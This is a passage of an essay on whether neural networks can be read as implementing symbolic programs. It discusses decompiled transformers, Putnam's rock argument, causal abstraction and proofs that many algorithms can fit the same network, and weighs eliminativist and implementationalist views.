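| | Networks that handled longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 |

One network learned to copy strings that contain no repeated tokens. Like Friedman and colleagues' letter-and-number program, its program stores the previous token at each position and then looks for a match, but the matching step is a single operation, "key equals query", instead of a list of cases. Ordinary training produced something close to a general rule, at least for the tokens in the network's vocabulary.

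Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Like Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, it averages over the text so far, but it also averages the marker at the start of the text, which always occurs once. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start markers. Longer texts shrink all three shares by the same factor, so the comparison stays correct and the calculation with averages carries out the symbolic rule.

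These programs come close to symbolic readings of whole networks, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits each cover one behaviour. It is still unclear whether the programs follow the same steps as the networks. A program may disagree with its network on up to a tenth of inputs, and the pruning again searches for a small set of parts that gives the desired output. Huang and colleagues rewarded agreement with the network rather than correct answers, which makes an invented program less likely. Drori's results are still a reason to check that the program's variables keep the same meaning in the unpruned network.

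Huang and colleagues treat the method's failures on the other networks as evidence about those networks, which probably rely on tangled shortcuts. They may be right, but the method also failed on five networks that did handle longer inputs, so a failure doesn't prove that no short program exists.

The networks had at most four layers, and each did one artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model. Parts of a model may be easier to describe this way, since some attention heads in large language models work like the copying program.

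## When a symbolic reading is more than a relabelling

The table below compares the main cases on the four tests for a symbolic reading and lists who supplied the symbols.

| Case | Who supplied the symbols | Explicit map | Steps match | Edits work as predicted | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman's next-word network | Elman, by inspecting clusters | No | Not tested | Not tested | Weak evidence |
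| Smolensky's tensor products | The designer | Yes | At the start and end only | Yes, by construction | Yes, by construction |
| Carmantini and colleagues' gait generator and parser | The designers | Yes | Yes | Should follow from the design | Yes, until precision runs out |
| Tracr's compiled transformers | The programmer | Yes | Yes | Should follow from the design | Yes, for listed tokens and lengths |
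| Litzenberger's adder | The designer | Yes | Yes | Should follow from the design | Yes, at one length |
| MicroAdder | Zarechnev and Claude, while shrinking it | For digit sums | Unclear for carries | Not tested | Unclear for carries |
| Astra's Breakout network | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Probably | Not tested | Yes, for the game states tested |
| DISCOVER on GPT-OSS | Researchers guessed the roles and fitted the vectors | Yes, fitted | No evidence | Mostly | Yes, except in arithmetic |
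| Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits | Researchers, after training | For single tasks | Roughly | Yes | Partly tested |
| Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs | Training, within a fixed template | Yes | Yes | Should follow from the code | Yes, for listed tokens |

The designed networks do best on matching steps, where evidence about ordinary trained networks is most limited. But having an explicit map to a symbol system may not mean much, because a determined person can write one for almost anything.

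### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every automaton with a finite number of states. He started with automata that take no input. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explained the argument and tried to answer it.

A rock can be described as running an automaton that alternates between states A and B from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from the surroundings keep changing the rock, so its exact physical state never repeats. We can therefore call every state it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and every other state B. Under these labels, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton would. With different labels, it could be described as running a different automaton.

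Chalmers objected that these labels only record what happened. A real implementation would still have moved from A to B if the day had been warmer. It would also need physical counterparts for any states the automaton has but didn't enter. A causal intervention tests this sort of requirement by putting a network into a state that its input would not have produced.

However, Chalmers found that this requirement isn't strict enough. If an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, the clock times and dial positions provide enough distinct states, in a dependable order, to stand for all the states of any automaton without inputs. A dial and a memory that records every input can likewise stand for the states of any automaton with inputs. For example, suppose one machine always outputs 0, while another works out whether its input is prime and then outputs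 0 regardless. With a dial and an input memory added, the first machine counts as implementing the second.

Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of parts. A fake implementation would have to copy the state of every part into every other part. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be more than 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

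Bishop replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, and Shagrir (2012) argued in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker version of it. But both were concerned with whether computation can explain minds. People who interpret networks usually want to know what a network would do in other circumstances, so counterfactuals clearly matter to them.

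The requirement of separate regions is more problematic. Tracr's networks satisfy it because each variable has its own dimensions. But it seems to exclude the German parser, which packs a string of symbols into one number, and any tensor product in which different words share units. Chalmers suspected that the requirement was too strict, but he also warned that it would lose its force if any overlapping pattern could count as a part.

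### Two readings of one network

Researchers now have a more flexible version of this requirement, called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It needs one map, τ, from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, from edits of the network to edits of the algorithm. For every edit *i* that ω covers, the following must hold:

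τ(Run(network with edit *i*)) = Run(algorithm with edit ω(*i*))

If we edit the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, we should get the same answer as if we translate the edit first and then run the algorithm. Before looking for the algorithm's variables, researchers may recode the activations, for example by rotating them, so that they can find variables spread over many units.

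Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. There are two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on this task and couldn't find the algorithm in any groups of units. They found it after they rotated a hidden layer's activations.

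Recoding can also find things that aren't there. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that solves the task differently. Its first unit records whether the first pair matches but isn't connected to the output. Its second unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it.

| First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Unit 1 | Unit 2 (the answer) | Are the units equal? |
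|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| No | No | 0 | 1 | No |

The last column is identical to the second, so someone could claim that the circuit follows the three-step algorithm after all, with unit 1 storing the first comparison and the equality of the two units storing the second.

Edits appear to confirm this. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so unit 1 is 1 and unit 2 is 0. If we change the first comparison to "no" and leave the second alone, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to yes. To make this edit, we set unit 1 to 0 and unit 2 to 1, because the units must stay unequal to preserve the second comparison. The output copies unit 2, so it changes to yes, as predicted. Every other edit of this kind also produces the predicted answer.

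On the simpler reading, unit 1 plays no part in producing the output, like the idle copying unit in the exclusive-or example. Changing unit 1 alone does not change the output. The edit worked only because the recoding required us to put the right answer into unit 2.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. If the recoding can be any reversible function, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof relies on a few assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that each layer has some state that leads to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

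Roughly, the first assumption means that a hidden state still contains all the information in the input, so the recoding can calculate the algorithm's variables from scratch. The second means that after any edit, the recoding can pick a hidden state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. Most of the algorithm's computation can therefore happen in the recoding rather than in the network.

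Sutter and colleagues also trained such recodings and measured how often the network gave the algorithm's answer after an edit. In one experiment, Pythia language models of four sizes had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one variable records whether the two names come up again in the same order or the reverse order.

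Only the two larger models learned the task, but a complex recoding made models of all four sizes match the algorithm on 100% of edits before any training. Their weights were still random, so they hadn't learned to track the order of names, and the match must reflect the recoding. With a linear recoding, which only takes weighted sums of activations, the largest model's match improved roughly as it learned the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

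Geiger and colleagues note that the recodings can be very hard to learn, even though the theorem guarantees they exist. On the pairs task, one of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried never got much above 50%. But the three-step algorithm got above 80% on an untrained network, so we can't rely on bad readings being hard to find.

### Thousands of readings of exclusive or

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found too many readings even without recoding. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which was small enough for them to test every subnetwork. They found 85 subnetworks that computed exclusive or correctly on their own. When they interpreted each unit as a logic gate such as "and" or "or", they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork.

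They also worked in the other direction, from two algorithms to groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' variables when edited. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their variables to groups of units. Of many such networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one reading by this method, and none did by the first. Larger networks had more readings. By the first method, the median rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five.

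These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two readings as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but a network might contain two copies of it. Cutting out a subnetwork can also create a circuit that the full network doesn't use, as Drori found with sparse transformers. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there is little evidence to distinguish one reading from another. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of readings fell, at least up to four gates.

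Still, two different algorithms passed every editing test on the same network, so passing these tests doesn't show that a reading is the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simpler reading would solve this problem, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

They also ask whether we need a single explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions. Two readings of a network could coexist in the same way if their predictions matched on everything we wanted to predict. For a safety check, though, their predictions would have to match on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

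### Which maps to allow

If only linear recodings are allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem no longer applies, and the bad reading of the two-unit circuit is ruled out. Suppose a linear recoding produced one number for the first comparison and another for the second. Unit 2, which determines the output, would be a weighted sum of these two numbers. The algorithm needs this sum to be high when the comparisons agree (yes-yes or no-no) and low when they differ (yes-no or no-yes). But the two high sums would have the same total as the two low ones, because each total includes both values of both numbers. Two high sums can't have the same total as two low ones, so no such recoding exists. A network without a hidden layer can't compute exclusive or for the same reason.

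The usual justification for this restriction is that units in the next layer also take weighted sums, so anything a linear map can extract is easily available to the network itself. But some networks use nonlinear codes. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Gödel codes aren't linear either, so requiring linearity would rule out the German parser, even though its designers can decode every state. Linearity is therefore a sensible default, but it can't be part of the definition of a symbolic reading. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they can't formally justify their own inclination towards linear maps.

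Fixing the map in advance blocks Putnam's argument, because his labels depend on what the rock did. To say which of the rock's states at 12:08 should count as B, we'd have to run the automaton ourselves. But a map fixed in advance can still perform the whole computation itself. For example, a network could just pass its input along while the map runs a program on that input and reports each intermediate result. So the map should also be much simpler than the computation we use it to find. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure this. They had the same argument about how complex a probe could be and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never resolved it.

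The third restriction is that the map must work on new cases, and whether it does can depend on which cases are tested. Sutter and colleagues' recodings worked on new sentences but failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training.

Russin and colleagues describe a toy language, invented by the philosopher Gareth Evans, that shows why it is informative to test with new elements. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised all 100 sentences. We can't tell the speakers apart by testing them on these sentences. But if we teach both a new name in one sentence, only the first will understand that name when it is combined with the other nine predicates. DISCOVER's test on unseen pairs uses the same idea.

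This restriction is the best justified, because we rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some recoding makes the edits work, but they deny that every such reading explains much. For example, if a child who does the pairs task with shapes and faces really uses the three-step algorithm, the child should also be able to do it with shapes and arrows.

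### Written codes and fitted codes

A designer's code easily meets these requirements, except sometimes linearity, because it exists before the network runs and usually takes only a short formula. But its symbols have no meaning outside the design. The gait generator's states stand for a cat's legs only because Carmantini and colleagues assigned them that meaning. If we connected the same network to four lamps, it would be a lighting controller with two patterns, and it would do just as well on all four tests.

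Geiger and colleagues suggest that an internal variable gets its meaning from its role between inputs and outputs that already have meanings. If two inputs represent faces, the variable that compares them can represent whether the faces have the same expression. On this view, there may be better grounds for assigning meaning to a language model's hidden states than to the gait generator's, because the language model's inputs and outputs are words people already use.

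A designer's code is also guaranteed to hold only for the weights the designer wrote. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting network, for example, Tracr's labels no longer matched its representations. After a designed network is compressed or retrained, the old labels are therefore a hypothesis that needs to be tested again.

A fitted code is a hypothesis, and a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. The code also has to predict something it wasn't fitted to. Quirke and Barez's reading of a trained adder correctly predicted errors on long carries, and DISCOVER handled pairs it had never seen. We learn more about the networks from these successes than from a designer's correct reading of an unaltered design, because the predictions could easily have been wrong.

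### What eliminativists can still say

McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) defended a view close to eliminativism in *Letting structure emerge*. They criticised models that explain thought as probabilistic reasoning over structured representations, calling the entities in these models "abstractions that are occasionally useful but often misleading", with no real basis in the processes that produce language and thought. In the same year, McClelland wrote more mildly in *Emergence in Cognitive Science* that people often see symbols as approximate characterisations of what simpler processes produce.

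The stronger claim, that the symbols have no real basis, is hard to maintain for GPT-OSS because edits based on them worked about nine times out of ten. McClelland and colleagues were writing about people, though, so this result counts against their claim only if human minds work similarly.

The milder claim, that a description of the network's own mechanism sometimes predicts its behaviour better than the symbolic description does, is better supported. For example, only a description of Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit as computing an average predicts its mistakes on long texts.

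Eliminativists can also question how we choose between readings that fit imperfectly. One Transformer Program was supposed to count numbers but output six when the count was seven. We can say simply that it counts, which is slightly wrong, or say more accurately that it counts but outputs six for seven. We can call the six a mistake only if we prefer the simpler description, and an eliminativist could say that this preference comes from us and not from the network. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may predict new behaviour better, which researchers can check for each network.

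### The implementational reply

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* argues against treating the success of neural networks as evidence for eliminativism. Language models write computer code very well, and the syntax of a programming language follows a formal grammar that its designers defined. So a network's success in a domain can't show that the domain has no symbolic rules.

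This is a good reply to anyone who argues directly from performance. But eliminativists can accept that Python has a grammar and still say that the network produces grammatical Python without using that grammar internally, and that people may do the same with English. The argument defends symbolic theories of languages, but it doesn't show that speakers, human or artificial, implement them.

An implementationalist needs evidence about the internal steps. The decompiled transformers come closest to providing it, but they are small and each does one artificial task. For large language models, the evidence from DISCOVER concerns what the network stores, not the steps it takes.

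### Symbols in the task or in the network

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, try to settle the dispute by separating levels of explanation, following the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution. A third level covers the physical machinery.

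They propose that symbols belong at the computational level, while neural networks give an increasingly complete account of the algorithmic level. They argue that the traditional evidence for symbols in the mind no longer distinguishes people from networks. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce new sentences and learn from few examples, but networks now do these things too, at least to some extent. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data.

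Learning from few examples is the weakest part of the comparison. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn a language from between 10 million and 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Networks trained on human amounts of text are much less impressive. Metalearning can reduce the gap, but its practice tasks often come from a symbolic system, as does much of the computer code and mathematics in a language model's training data. Networks may therefore need symbols in their training even if they don't use them internally.

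This proposal explains why both sides have found the evidence encouraging, but it doesn't help much with reading a network. The two solutions to exclusive or have the same description at the computational level because they solve the same problem. Explaining what a hidden unit does requires a description at the algorithmic level.

Griffiths and colleagues see implementation and elimination as two ends of a range and expect today's networks to fall between them. They say the case for symbols at the algorithmic level now needs either new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbol systems. One of them, R. Thomas McCoy, later co-wrote the DISCOVER paper, which supplies some of this evidence.
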